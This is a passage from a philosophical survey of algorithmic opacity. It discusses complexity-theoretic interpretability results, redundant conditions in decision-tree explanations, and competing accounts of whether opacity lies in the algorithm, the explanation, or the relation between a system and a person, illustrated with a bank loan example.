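Søgaard's verdicts depend on judging whether a model has become hard to understand. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, instead measure how much computation it takes to answer a given question about a model's decision. If answering it takes less computation for one class of models than for another, the first class is more interpretable with respect to that question.

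Suppose the bank gives three points for a steady job, two for low debts, one for a clean payment record and one for savings, and lends to anyone with at least four. An applicant with low debts and a clean record, but no job or savings, scores three and is refused. Barceló and colleagues define the minimum change required as the smallest number of details that would have to change to flip the decision. Here it is one, since savings alone would have brought her to four points. A sufficient reason is a set of details that guarantees the decision whatever the others are. The smallest one for her refusal contains two details, no job and no savings, because an applicant with neither can score at most three. Neither detail is enough alone, because an applicant without a job can still reach four points and one without savings can reach six.

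Another question is how many combinations of an applicant's details lead to a loan when some of those details are fixed. For applicants without a job, the other three details have eight possible combinations, and only one leads to a loan.

Barceló and colleagues studied these questions for three classes of models with yes-or-no inputs. Free binary decision diagrams are decision trees whose branches may rejoin, but no path may test the same input twice. Perceptrons add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, as the bank's points system does. Multilayer networks put layers of simple nonlinear units between input and output.

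| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set guarantee it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| How many completions lead to a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

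Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no known method finds one in polynomial time in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but again no known method always finds one in polynomial time. Theorists think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than either, and #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still. All these comparisons rest on standard but unproved assumptions, such as that P differs from NP.

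Multilayer networks are the hardest class for the first three questions and tie with perceptrons for the fourth, which fits the common belief that they are the least interpretable. The ranking of the two simpler classes depends on the question. They tie on the smallest change. The smallest guaranteeing set is easier to find for perceptrons, because a program can sort the details by how much each contributed and take the largest contributors first. For a decision diagram, the program may have to search a vast number of combinations, and the problem is NP-complete even for ordinary trees. Counting is easier for decision diagrams, because a program can add up the counts from the bottom branches to the top. For perceptrons, it amounts to counting the selections of items that fit in a knapsack of limited capacity.

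Perceptrons' disadvantage in counting is less serious than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that it disappears if the weights are small whole numbers, as in a typical points system, and that a program can approximate the count efficiently whatever the weights. Neither result holds for multilayer networks.

They also compared shallow networks with deep ones, using a finer theory that measures difficulty by more than one quantity. If a further assumption of that theory holds and the number of digits in each weight is limited, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. This supports the idea that depth adds to opacity, though the theorem doesn't show that the task is harder with seven layers than with six.

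### What happens when the question changes

Later work has applied the same method to other questions. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) considers how much about an applicant could change without changing the decision. A bank might tell her that it would have refused her even if her debts had been lower and her savings larger. This question is again easier to answer for perceptrons and decision diagrams than for multilayer networks, and it is as hard as finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision.

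The ranking shifts more when the question concerns the whole model. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) look for the smallest set of inputs that determines the decision for every possible applicant. In the bank's points system, that set includes every input, because each one changes the decision for some applicant. For decision diagrams, this whole-model problem takes polynomial time, although the version for a single decision is NP-complete. For perceptrons, the single-decision problem is easy, but the whole-model problem is coNP-complete. It is also coNP-complete for multilayer networks, so hidden layers don't change its complexity class.

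This is because every non-constant model has only one minimal set of this kind, so a program can try dropping the inputs one by one, in any order, and always end with the same set. A single decision, by contrast, can have exponentially many minimal sets, and the program may have to search among them for the smallest. For perceptrons, even checking whether an input ever matters is hard, because the program must find out whether some combination of the other weights comes close enough to the threshold for that input to change the output. This check is hard only if the weights have many digits, so a bank that uses small whole-number points would not have this problem.

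*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) studies another question about whole models: which conditions does everyone who receives a given decision meet? It examines how hard the question is to answer for several families of classifiers and several definitions of the smallest answer.

Requiring a guarantee for every possible applicant is so strict that the resulting set often contains nearly all the inputs. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, therefore look for inputs that preserve the decision with, say, 95% probability. Earlier work had shown that finding such a set for a single decision, with no input that could be dropped, is NP-hard even for a decision tree. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that finding one for a whole model takes polynomial time for trees, and also for neural networks if a fixed sample of data stands in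 for the full range of applicants.

A small example shows why averaging over applicants helps. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if either of two conditions holds. Each condition holds for half of all applicants, independently of the other, and one applicant meets only the first. With no inputs fixed, the model gives a random applicant the same answer as her three times in four. If we fix her failure to meet the second condition, agreement drops to one in two. Adding information has made the explanation worse, so a program can't safely add or drop inputs one at a time. Averaged over all applicants, however, fixing the second condition raises agreement from 62.5% to 75%. Bassan and colleagues prove that fixing more inputs never lowers this average.

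Some questions about a whole model fall into the same tractable complexity class for a neural network as for a decision tree. Anyone who calls networks intrinsically less interpretable because of computational complexity therefore needs to specify the question.

### Redundant conditions in decision trees

Decision trees are the usual example of a transparent model, and Søgaard's test relies on them. Leo Breiman, a pioneer of the method, wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) dispute this in *On Explaining Decision Trees*. People usually explain a tree's decision by listing the tests on its path, but many of those tests may be irrelevant to the result. In one of their examples, a tree is used to decide whether to play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, it tests the humidity, then the outlook, and predicts play. The overcast sky guarantees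 that prediction whatever the humidity, so the explanation doesn't need the humidity test.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that the surplus can be much larger. Suppose a bank refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. A decision tree has to test the signs one at a time, and it refuses the applicant as soon as it finds one. Whatever the order, an applicant whose only warning sign is tested last will follow a path of ten conditions, although that sign alone guaranteed her refusal. With more signs the path grows, while the sufficient reason still has one condition.

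Redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues examined trees from textbooks and surveys, trees they trained on public datasets, and published trees that other researchers had optimised to be as small and accurate as possible. Between 55% and 75% of the paths in the optimised trees contained at least one redundant condition, and in one path three of the five conditions were redundant. On some larger datasets, a path could have more than seven times as many redundant conditions as necessary ones.

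They conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, we should not call decision trees interpretable. But they also provide programs that remove the redundant conditions in polynomial time, and in practice almost instantly. This is consistent with the finding that the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard to compute, because the programs only find a sufficient set from which no condition can be dropped. A different set of inputs may be sufficient and smaller.

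Again, whether a condition is redundant depends on the question. The applicant with one warning sign may ask what would have got her the loan. Removing that sign would have been enough, but only because the other nine were absent. Those nine conditions therefore matter for her next application, even though they were irrelevant to her refusal.

### Do these arguments find opacity in the algorithm itself?

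Inference-opacity and training-opacity are both defined by what expert humans cannot say about a network. Søgaard's argument about size also relies on a human limit, the capacity of short-term memory. He grants that every calculation in a network is explicit and could in theory be printed out, but argues that there are too many for us to grasp. A being with a much larger memory might find the same network transparent.

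Supporters of the algorithm view can accept this. A berry is poisonous only to some kinds of animal, but the poison is still in the berry. Opacity could likewise belong to the model, given limits that all humans share, and it would not vary from one applicant to the next. The comparison doesn't settle which tools experts may use to inspect the model. With the program that Izza and colleagues describe, an expert can see at once that one warning sign was enough for a refusal. If inspection includes such programs, an unchanged model can become less opaque because someone writes a better program. Without them, even experts may be unable to say which of a decision tree's conditions mattered.

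Søgaard's test is weak in a different way, because it assumes some of what it sets out to show. He concludes that nonlinearity doesn't make models opaque because small trees are nonlinear and transparent. Someone who believes that nonlinearity does make models opaque could deny that these trees are transparent, and the test gives no independent reason to think that they are. This circularity matters little for the tree that sorts coloured objects, which anyone can follow, but it matters more for larger models. Whenever a chain of nonlinear rules or a mixture of variables becomes hard to follow, Søgaard attributes the difficulty to size, so his test can never show that another property causes opacity.

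He considers the related objection that the five properties might cause opacity only in combination. He replies that not all networks have all five, and that other methods are also large, instrumental and incremental. His example is online random forests, collections of trees that update as data arrive, which he says are usually considered transparent. If that included large forests, it would contradict his claim that size is sufficient for opacity, and he avoids this only by adding that *small* forests are transparent. He found no counterexample, and from this he draws the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque.

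Søgaard's hypothesis has counterexamples if "small" refers to the number of parameters, as his definition of size implies. One such rule takes a number x between 0 and 1, replaces it with 3.9x(1 − x), repeats this a hundred times, and outputs 1 if the result is above one half. The rule has a couple of parameters and fits on one line. Yet changing the fifteenth decimal place of x can change the answer, and an expert can say little about why a particular x leads to 1 without working through all hundred steps. Søgaard could reply that a hundred steps make the rule large. His hypothesis would then be about the length of the calculation, which is closer to what Humphreys had in mind.

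Complexity measures don't refer to human experts, which makes them the most promising basis for calling opacity intrinsic. But they describe how difficulty grows across an infinite family of models, so they can't be used to establish whether a particular model is opaque. For example, a network with ten yes-or-no inputs belongs to a family for which finding the smallest input change that alters the output is NP-complete, yet a computer can find it by trying all 1,024 possible inputs. Conversely, a computer may quickly analyse a decision tree with a billion branches, which no person could read. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis concerns the worst case and depends on which questions one picks, and they do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability. Picking the questions also involves assuming what an explanation should look like. A loan applicant may want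 to know why the bank treats certain inputs as signs of risk, which a set of inputs that guarantees a refusal doesn't explain.

### What remains intrinsic

Some features of a model don't depend on who is examining it, such as the number of steps in its calculation, the number of inputs needed to guarantee a given decision, and whether a different order of training data would have produced different weights. Some of these are properties of the function the model computes, and others depend on how that function is written down. For example, suppose a bank's rule is "Refuse anyone with at least one of ten warning signs." An equivalent decision tree has a path that checks all ten signs, although one is enough for a refusal. The redundant checks come from the tree, but one sign would still be enough if the bank used a network that gave the same answers, because that is a property of the function.

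Facts of this kind limit what any explanation can achieve. Suppose a bank collects 1,001 yes-or-no signals about each applicant and refuses her if most of them are bad. The rule is short and easy to understand. Yet no set of fewer than 501 signals can guarantee any decision, so the bank cannot truthfully give a refused applicant a short list of facts that guaranteed her refusal. Neither better education for her nor better software for the bank would change that. But if 510 of her signals were bad, the bank could tell her that turning any ten of them good would have got her the loan.

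## What would it mean for opacity to lie in the explanation?

On the explanation view, the bank makes a refusal less opaque when it tells the applicant how many of her signals would have to turn good for her to be approved, even though its rule stays the same.

Few authors define opacity exactly this way. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, comes close by treating opacity, for his purposes, as "the antonym of explainability", though he traces it to the secrecy, complexity and inscrutability of computer systems. Burrell (2016) calls algorithms opaque in the sense that people who receive a classification rarely have "any concrete sense of how or why" the inputs led to it. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes Burrell's sentence and objects that it describes a special case, "shallow opacity", in which a system is opaque only to its users. Vaassen has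 worked out the explanation view most fully.

### Causes that a person can grasp

Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. He takes his test for causes mainly from the philosopher James Woodward. In Vaassen's example, a rejected job applicant would have had a better chance with better references. To grasp the explanation, the applicant has to know that his references caused the rejection and understand how the result varies with them. He doesn't need to know the mechanism, just as most people understand that turning a switch makes the music louder without knowing what connects the switch to the loudspeaker.

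Some true causal statements do nothing to reduce opacity. Vaassen gives the example of telling the applicant that he got a rejection letter because he applied, which is too little information to be of interest. It might also be true that his application activated node 64879508, which inhibited node 45009783245, but this doesn't help someone who doesn't know what the nodes do. Taylor (2023) similarly argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that telling people an opaque system made the decision is an answer of a sort, but inadequate for most purposes.

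An applicant who throws away a clear letter unread was still "in a position to" grasp the reasons, but one whose bank keeps them secret is not, however clever she is. Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity are therefore different causes of the same condition. Similarly, Besold and Uckelman regard technical illiteracy and the mismatch between machine and human reasoning as very different problems, but hold that developers can address both by enabling systems to explain themselves. Someone who holds the algorithm view would be more likely to prescribe education for the first and a simpler model for the second.

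On Vaassen's definition, a system is always opaque *to* someone, so the same hiring program can be opaque to the applicant and transparent to its developer. He therefore also holds a version of the relational view, in which the question is always what causes the system's outcomes.

### Opacity and autonomy

Vaassen illustrates what opacity takes away from people by imagining a government that sends every job application through a program called GOV-1. Careful analysis has shown that no team of humans or rival program picks better candidates. Applicants can ask for a second assessment by another system, the government takes responsibility for any mistakes, and the public trusts it. But applicants don't know how GOV-1 weighs their answers to its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for high grades or a place on an exchange programme, or whether she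 was wrong to give up her role in the student union for an extra maths course. She also can't sensibly weigh the job against starting a family or learning the sitar.

Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine autonomy even when a system is reliable, fair and accountable. He uses "autonomy" to mean the ability to shape one's life according to one's own goals. He adds that opacity undermines responsibility, because someone who doesn't know how to reach a goal has less control over whether she reaches it.

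She doesn't need to know every cause. A Twitter handle without numerals might raise the chances of a white woman with a foreign law degree by 0.02 percent and make no difference to anyone else. It is more useful to know that GOV-1 almost never accepts people without a university degree. Vaassen argues that analysts can look for such robust patterns by comparing a program's inputs with its outputs, without examining its inner workings, though he concedes that they may mistake correlation for causation.

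Publishing the patterns also has drawbacks. If students learn that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, they may join only to improve their chances, and membership may stop being a sign of skill in argument. If GOV-1 favours graduates of expensive private universities, publishing that fact mainly helps people who can afford the fees.

The autonomy argument gives a good reason to tell people what affects important decisions about them. It is a stronger argument for giving applicants general information before they apply than for sending a letter about one refusal, because by the time the letter arrives the student has already chosen her courses. But it gives less reason to call the lack of this information "opacity". A supporter of the algorithm view could accept every step of the argument and still say that GOV-1 is an opaque program whose owners owe applicants some causal information.

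### Explanation as communication

Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, starts from how people explain themselves to one another. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that listeners construct their own understanding from what a speaker says, rather than receiving the speaker's thought. A colleague who explains a decision therefore reformulates it to suit our question, and succeeds if we understand enough to "respond, object, elaborate".

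Esposito argues that machines can do the same. Like Lipton, she thinks developers can explain a system after the fact without reducing its performance. She expects that most explanations will contain different information from what the machine used.

Esposito treats transparency as an inherent characteristic of some systems, so a machine can explain itself successfully and remain opaque. Strictly speaking, then, she does not place opacity in the explanation, but she shares the explanation view's remedy, which is to improve what the system communicates to people without changing the system itself.

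Vaassen and Esposito disagree about whether people need to know the causes of a decision. Esposito thinks it is enough for them to get reasons they can understand. Vaassen mentions hiring committees whose members have an implicit bias against foreign-sounding names but don't consciously intend to discriminate. Such a committee could give a rejected candidate reasons that he understands, disputes and discusses at length without ever learning that his name made the difference. The explanation seems to have succeeded by Esposito's criterion, but the committee is still opaque to him by Vaassen's.

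Esposito could reply that explanations should also give people some control over a decision, including the ability to contest it, and that misleading reasons don't give them that control. This is a fair reply, but it means the reasons have to match the causes after all, at least where the candidate relies on those reasons.

### Opacity from too much information

An organisation can also make a decision harder to understand by the way it presents information. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, list six types of opacity, three of which are Burrell's. The first of the other three is "unwitting" opacity, which arises when staff don't think to record facts about the decision process that a later reviewer would need. The other two arise when an organisation provides too much information, the wrong kind, or information in an inaccessible form. This opacity is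 "strategic" if the organisation does it deliberately, and "inadvertent" if it hasn't considered what the recipients need.

Cobbe and colleagues credit the strategic and inadvertent types to *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016), an article about organisations in general. *Managing Opacity* defines information as visible if someone has recorded and stored it, its owners have approved its release, and outsiders can find and interpret it. Stohl and colleagues propose that past some point, contrary to the usual assumption, more visibility reduces transparency because important facts get lost among unimportant ones. An organisation can cause this by accident, by sending so many messages that people stop reading them, or deliberately, to hide something while appearing to comply with disclosure rules. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not measure where the turning point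 lies.

Cobbe and colleagues changed the idea slightly when they borrowed it. Their table attributes both types of opacity to inaccessible presentation, whereas Stohl and colleagues describe opacity that arises even though the information is highly accessible. The discrepancy may come from an ambiguity in the original article, which counts the effort of obtaining information as part of its accessibility. In a disclosure of ten thousand pages, each page may be easy to open and read, but the answer is still inaccessible because finding the one sentence that matters could take weeks.

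Suppose our applicant asks why the bank refused her, and the bank sends her all one million weights of its network. Together with her application, these weights determine the refusal, yet she understands it no better than before. A useful reply would describe the same model and decision and differ only in what the bank chose to include and how it worded the reply, so it is natural to call the message itself opaque.

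The claim that an unintelligible explanation is itself opaque is mostly implied. Stohl and colleagues come closest to stating it when they describe how organisations can increase "the opacity of seemingly transparent messages". In the tactic they describe, an organisation first briefs selected audiences in terms that suit it, and those people later read the full announcement less carefully because they think they already know its contents. Lazar writes that an explanation that satisfies an expert "may be impenetrable for a layperson", and Vaassen dismisses the explanation in terms of nodes as unhelpful, but both apply the word "opaque" to systems rather than to explanations.

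Cobbe and colleagues would also find a better letter inadequate. They argue that problems often originate outside the model, for example in an organisation's purpose in using it, and that explaining models to the people they affect leaves those people with the burden of challenging decisions. They want organisations to keep records that let courts, regulators and others review the whole process, and they want the content and form of each account to suit its recipient.

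### Can anyone fully explain a neural network?

The explanation view assumes that someone could supply an explanation. Demichelis (2024) argues in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* that we can interpret neural networks but not fully explain them. He reserves "explainability" for accounts as unambiguous as mathematics, whereas interpretations are partial and leave some uncertainty about causes.

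He argues that an explanation has to leave things out. In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, cartographers make a map as large as the empire it depicts, and later generations find it useless. Similarly, an account of a network that omitted nothing would be as hard to follow as the network. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) describes the same tradeoff, in which an explanation becomes easier to grasp as it leaves out more detail.

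Demichelis also argues from how networks learn. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that we learn what words mean from how people use them, and that no set of rules fully captures this use. Demichelis thinks networks are in a similar position, because developers train them on examples instead of giving them rules. He compares networks that identify wolves by the snow around them to the linguist in W. V. O. Quine's thought experiment. A speaker of an unknown language points to a rabbit and says "gavagai", and the linguist can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or its whiskers. Demichelis concludes that it makes no sense to ask what rule a network uses to call one animal a cat and another a dog.

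The argument from maps applies to every explanation, including one of a bank's short points formula, so it can't show that neural networks are special. Vaassen similarly replies to critics of simplified explanations that every explanation of an event omits an enormous number of contributing details, and that what matters is whether it omits something crucial.

The argument from Wittgenstein is more specific to networks, but it conflates two senses of "rule". A trained image classifier follows a rule in the sense that a fixed formula turns the pixels into a label, though we may be unable to state that rule in words such as "whiskers" and "tail". Demichelis himself accepts that someone could see all the calculations without understanding them.

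Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, reach the opposite conclusion, that neural networks are already explainable. They apply four standard philosophical accounts of explanation, on one of which we explain an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Their example is a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms and that matched expert assessments 90% of the time in clinical use. To explain one of its ratings, someone could deduce it from the pixel values, every weight and connection, and the rule that the network picks the most probable category. A larger network only makes the deduction longer, so complexity can make the explanation harder to understand but cannot make the network unexplainable.

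Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand, for instance by restricting it to a single patient. For Demichelis, by contrast, interpretation is what remains when explanation is impossible.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "explanation". Neither side thinks a list of weights would help a typical patient, so on the explanation view her result remains opaque to her either way. Both sides also leave room for useful disclosure. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that even when nobody can explain an algorithm technically, its owner can often disclose its goal or its training data. The paper adds that opacity can help decision-makers avoid accountability, so others should not take their claims about opacity at face value. Demichelis similarly warns that highly theoretical discussions too often conceal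 bad faith or laziness.

### Missing, baffling and false explanations

Suppose again that the bank's network refused the applicant because of her postcode. The bank could give no reasons, send her the network's million weights, or send a clear letter that wrongly cites her debts as the reason.

If the bank says nothing, she has no explanation. If it sends the weights, she has one she can't follow, or none at all if Demichelis is right about what counts as an explanation. In both cases, no explanation she can understand is available, so the explanation view correctly classes the refusal as opaque. The distinction between the two failures still matters, because a bank could satisfy a bare duty to give reasons by sending the weights. Vaassen makes this point about the law, saying that a right to *an* explanation is not enough.

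The false letter is a harder case for the explanation view. The applicant understands every word of it, so if an understandable account were all she needed, the refusal would no longer be opaque. Yet the letter may leave her worse off than no letter would, because she might spend a year paying off her debts, apply again and be refused again. The explanation view must therefore also require that the explanation be true.

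Vaassen's definition already requires accuracy, because a letter that names the wrong factor contains no causal explanation for the applicant to grasp. Lazar gets a similar result by defining explanation as communicating information that enables an audience to reach a "justified understanding". He says the feeling of understanding is not enough, since followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt think they understand American politics. His condition may be stricter than Vaassen's. If a bank clerk guesses the reason correctly, the letter is true, but it is doubtful whether the applicant's understanding is justified.

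Requiring the whole truth would be too strict, since every explanation simplifies. *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* defends explanations from a separate, simpler system. It compares them to idealised scientific models, which misrepresent their subject but can still provide genuine understanding of it. It is reasonable to require that the letter be right about anything the applicant is likely to rely on. If it says that lower debts would have got her the loan, that must be true. It matters much less if the letter describes the network as though it were a points system.

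With this condition added, people can no longer tell for themselves whether a decision is opaque to them. Demichelis writes that only people's subjective sense of understanding can serve as evidence that they have understood, but the false letter may give the applicant the same sense of understanding as the true one.

### Where explanations come to an end

The explanation view also faces a regress. Suppose the letter says the applicant's debt ratio was too high, and she asks what a debt ratio is. The bank replies that it is her monthly repayments divided by her income, and she asks which repayments count. Each answer is a further explanation that she may not understand. If she always needed another explanation to understand the last one, no decision would ever become clear to her.

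Demichelis finds this regress in Wittgenstein. Applying a rule requires an interpretation, which can only consist of more rules. The theory of Erasmus and colleagues allows a similar sequence, because interpreting an explanation yields another explanation, which may also need interpreting.

The regress depends on the assumption that understanding always requires a further explanation. Vaassen's volume switch is a counterexample. A person understands the switch, in the relevant sense, if she knows how turning it affects the sound, and she can know this without a theory of switches. Similarly, once the applicant can tell which changes would alter the bank's answer, she doesn't need an explanation of the explanation. Esposito's criterion also ends the regress with a person's ability to respond to the explanation, object to it or build on it.

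In technical work, explanations also stop by convention. Erasmus and colleagues borrow the idea that a description of a mechanism "bottoms out" at a level a discipline accepts as unproblematic. Engineers who explain the mammogram network can stop at its layers and weights and ignore the electrical circuits, unless there are signs that the hardware affects the ratings.

The applicant may also wonder how she can know that the letter is true. If an auditor certifies it, she can ask why she should trust the auditor. Her ability to use the letter doesn't answer the question, because a false letter seems just as usable until she applies again. It would help more if the bank let her enter changed figures in a trial application, scored by the same model, so that she could see whether the answer changes as described in the letter.

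How detailed an explanation must be also depends on its purpose. Lazar argues that those who govern owe explanations mainly to the political community, and that these explanations need only enable a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether those governing are using their power legitimately and with proper authority. He cites Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent thousands of debt notices to people it deemed to have been overpaid benefits. The important fact, which emerged in a class action, was that the system averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Citizens could judge that without studying the code, though someone disputing the amount on her own notice would need to know more.

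*Explanation for Whom?* describes a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same chart of how much each input contributed to a decision, but disagree about whether it explains anything. Both could be right if they were trying to answer different questions.

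## Is opacity a relation between a system and a person?

The relational view would explain how the developer and the regulator could both be right about the chart. It originated in the philosophy of computer simulations, which calculate step by step how a system such as the climate would develop.

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. He argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could in practice follow so many computations.

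Opacity depends on both the person and the time. One reader of a mathematical proof may need a certain step to accept the theorem, while another finds it too trivial to count. Humphreys says that if mathematicians discovered functions that exactly solved equations computers now solve by long approximation, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque, though the model itself would be unchanged.

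### Checking every step

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, try to make "epistemically relevant elements" more precise. They treat the process as a justification, like an argument that runs from premises to a conclusion, and the relevant elements as its steps. A process is opaque to someone who "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all of these steps, where surveying means checking them in a finite time. Their discussion treats either failure as enough for opacity, although the "and" in the definition requires both. Read literally, the definition would make a bank's network transparent to anyone with a printout of its weights, because that person has access to every step.

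They give the example of a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who knows how the computer's circuits work. She can justify every step, so the program is not opaque to her. She can also count a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, as a single step, because she knows what happens inside it. Someone who knew less would have to break it down further, so even the number of steps depends on who is checking.

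Durán and Formanek also ask what "impossible" means in the definition of essential opacity. It is logically possible to check a trillion additions, so if "impossible" meant logically impossible, no finite calculation would be essentially opaque. They settle on a common-sense reading, in which something is impossible if human beings, with finite time, space and mental capacity, can't do it.

However, a refused applicant may need an explanation rather than a way to check the calculation. If the bank's network has a million weights and she spends ten seconds on each multiplication, she could check her score in about a year of eight-hour days. She would then know that the bank had calculated her score correctly, but she might still have no idea why it refused her.

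### Checked but not understood

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, makes this objection with a thought experiment. A super-scientist knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. She may know that a variable was above 0.8 at one step and above 1 at the next without grasping that the first fact helps to explain the second. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if a computation had gone wrong. Beisbart concludes that Durán and Formanek have described only the familiar problem of verification, making sure that a program solves its equations correctly.

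He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the extent that it is difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This makes opacity a disposition to resist people's attempts to understand. If one glance at a bank's formula would be enough to know it, the formula isn't opaque just because someone has never looked. And if "opaque" meant "impossible to understand", nobody could ever overcome opacity.

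Beisbart illustrates the difference between knowing and understanding with HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know why the simulation gave that figure if she knows the starting conditions, the model's equations and the evidence that the program solves them well enough. To understand why, she must also be able to work out how the figure would change if, say, the model treated clouds differently, or what changes would lower it to 0.32 metres. She could find out by running the simulation again, but Beisbart argues that the computer time required makes this difficult. A low-resolution version of the model took about four hours of processor time to simulate one month.

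This reply doesn't apply to loans, because a scoring network can process a changed application in a fraction of a second. By this standard, how opaque the network is to the applicant depends largely on whether the bank allows trial applications.

### Secrecy, illiteracy and scale

Jenna Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. One way to find out who or what is responsible for each form is to ask what would have to change for it to go away.

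Secrecy belongs to the institution, since a bank can end it by publishing its formula unchanged. An applicant may still be unable to read the formula because of technical illiteracy, which belongs to her and which a course in statistics could remedy. But the bank could also explain the formula in plain English, so that she could understand it without the training.

Opacity from scale most plausibly belongs to the algorithm, since a smaller model would be easier to follow. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats this third form as a variant of Humphreys's notion and criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself. But this form of opacity, like Søgaard's argument about size, depends on human limits, so it also involves a person. The institution can contribute to opacity as well. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use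 of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that if developers retrain a system every few weeks or months, each version may be obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. An expert who needed a year to understand the model would then not have enough time.

### Different questions about one system

Burrell lists what stops people from seeing how a system works. The philosopher Kathleen Creel separates three things they might want to see. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* summarises her account, a person may know how an algorithm functions as a whole, how programmers have realised it in code, and how the program actually ran, including its hardware and input data. A person can know one of these without knowing the others. For example, a bank may publish a clear formula for loan decisions, but a programmer may have typed a plus sign for a minus, or a clerk may have attached someone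 else's record to the application. In either case, the applicant could understand the formula and still be wrong about why the bank refused her. Creel argues that anyone trying to reduce opacity needs to consider all three kinds of knowledge.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2022), in *Reasoning about algorithmic opacity*, divide an algorithm into its input, its procedure and its output. They call an algorithm opaque to a person at a given time if she lacks a justification for at least one of these. Their example is a neural network that recognises faces. Its user may not know which images it learned from or what the calculations in its hidden layers do. They also describe output opacity, in which the user knows that two photographs show the same person but the network has judged otherwise. Here they seem to confuse opacity with error. An engineer may have no justification for believing the output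 and still know exactly why the network failed to match the photographs, perhaps because one face was in shadow.

Carlos Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and distinguishes the questions that different stakeholders are likely to ask about a machine-learning system. On his account, a good explanation answers a stakeholder's question in a way that lets her perform her role. For example, a developer repairing a scoring network needs to know how it works inside, while a loan officer may only need to know what its scores mean.

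Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, who credits Zednik with stressing this dependence on the agent, explicitly describes opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system. He distinguishes three kinds by who is in the dark:

- With *shallow* opacity, the people whom a decision affects don't know how the system reached it, but the institution knows or could find out.
- With *standard* opacity, the experts don't know either.
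- With *deep* opacity, even the best experts cannot possibly know.

The boundary between standard and deep opacity is blurred. Müller says at one point that an expert can overcome standard opacity, and at another that standard opacity concerns what experts can know "even after research". His examples also suggest two different subjects. Shallow and standard opacity concern how a system reached a decision, but deep opacity concerns what anyone could ever learn from a set of data. A company may release records without names, believing them to be anonymous, and someone may later identify the people in them by combining the records with another dataset. Nobody can rule this out in advance, because nobody knows what methods or datasets will exist. This is a serious problem for anyone asked to consent to the use of her data, but it would arise even if the records were in a simple, readable spreadsheet.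 Deep opacity is therefore a different problem from the opacity of neural networks, not a more extreme version of it, and it needs a different remedy. Müller suggests collecting less identifiable data. For instance, a randomly chosen half of the people in a survey could give random answers, so that statisticians can still estimate the totals but nobody can tell whether a particular person's answer is true.

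### The case against the received view

Facchini and Termine argue that explainable AI researchers overlook these differences when they treat neural networks as intrinsically more opaque than decision trees or rules. They give two cases in which other scientists judge differently.

According to Facchini and Termine, scientists who build computational models of the human visual system regard deep neural networks as *more* transparent than models made of explicit rules. A network can imitate high-level features of human vision and, unlike a rule-based model, show how a somewhat brain-like architecture without symbols or rules could produce them.

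In the other case, a molecular biologist wants to understand how certain mutations lead to a disease. A decision tree and a neural network might both predict the disease from a patient's genome, but neither describes the mechanism that links the mutations to the disease. Facchini and Termine think she would probably call the two models equally opaque.

They suggest that the received view is popular because most researchers in explainable AI are computer scientists, who wrongly assume that everyone shares their purposes. These researchers usually want to understand how a system works internally and check that it is reliable, and both tasks are easier with a small set of rules.

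A defender of the algorithm view can reasonably reply that the biologist may be able to follow every branch of the decision tree, and that the disease is then what remains opaque to her. Likewise, the vision scientist may find the network illuminating as a model of the brain and still be unable to say why it labelled a particular photograph "cat". Neither scientist contradicts the computer scientist, because neither is talking about how easy the model's workings are to follow.

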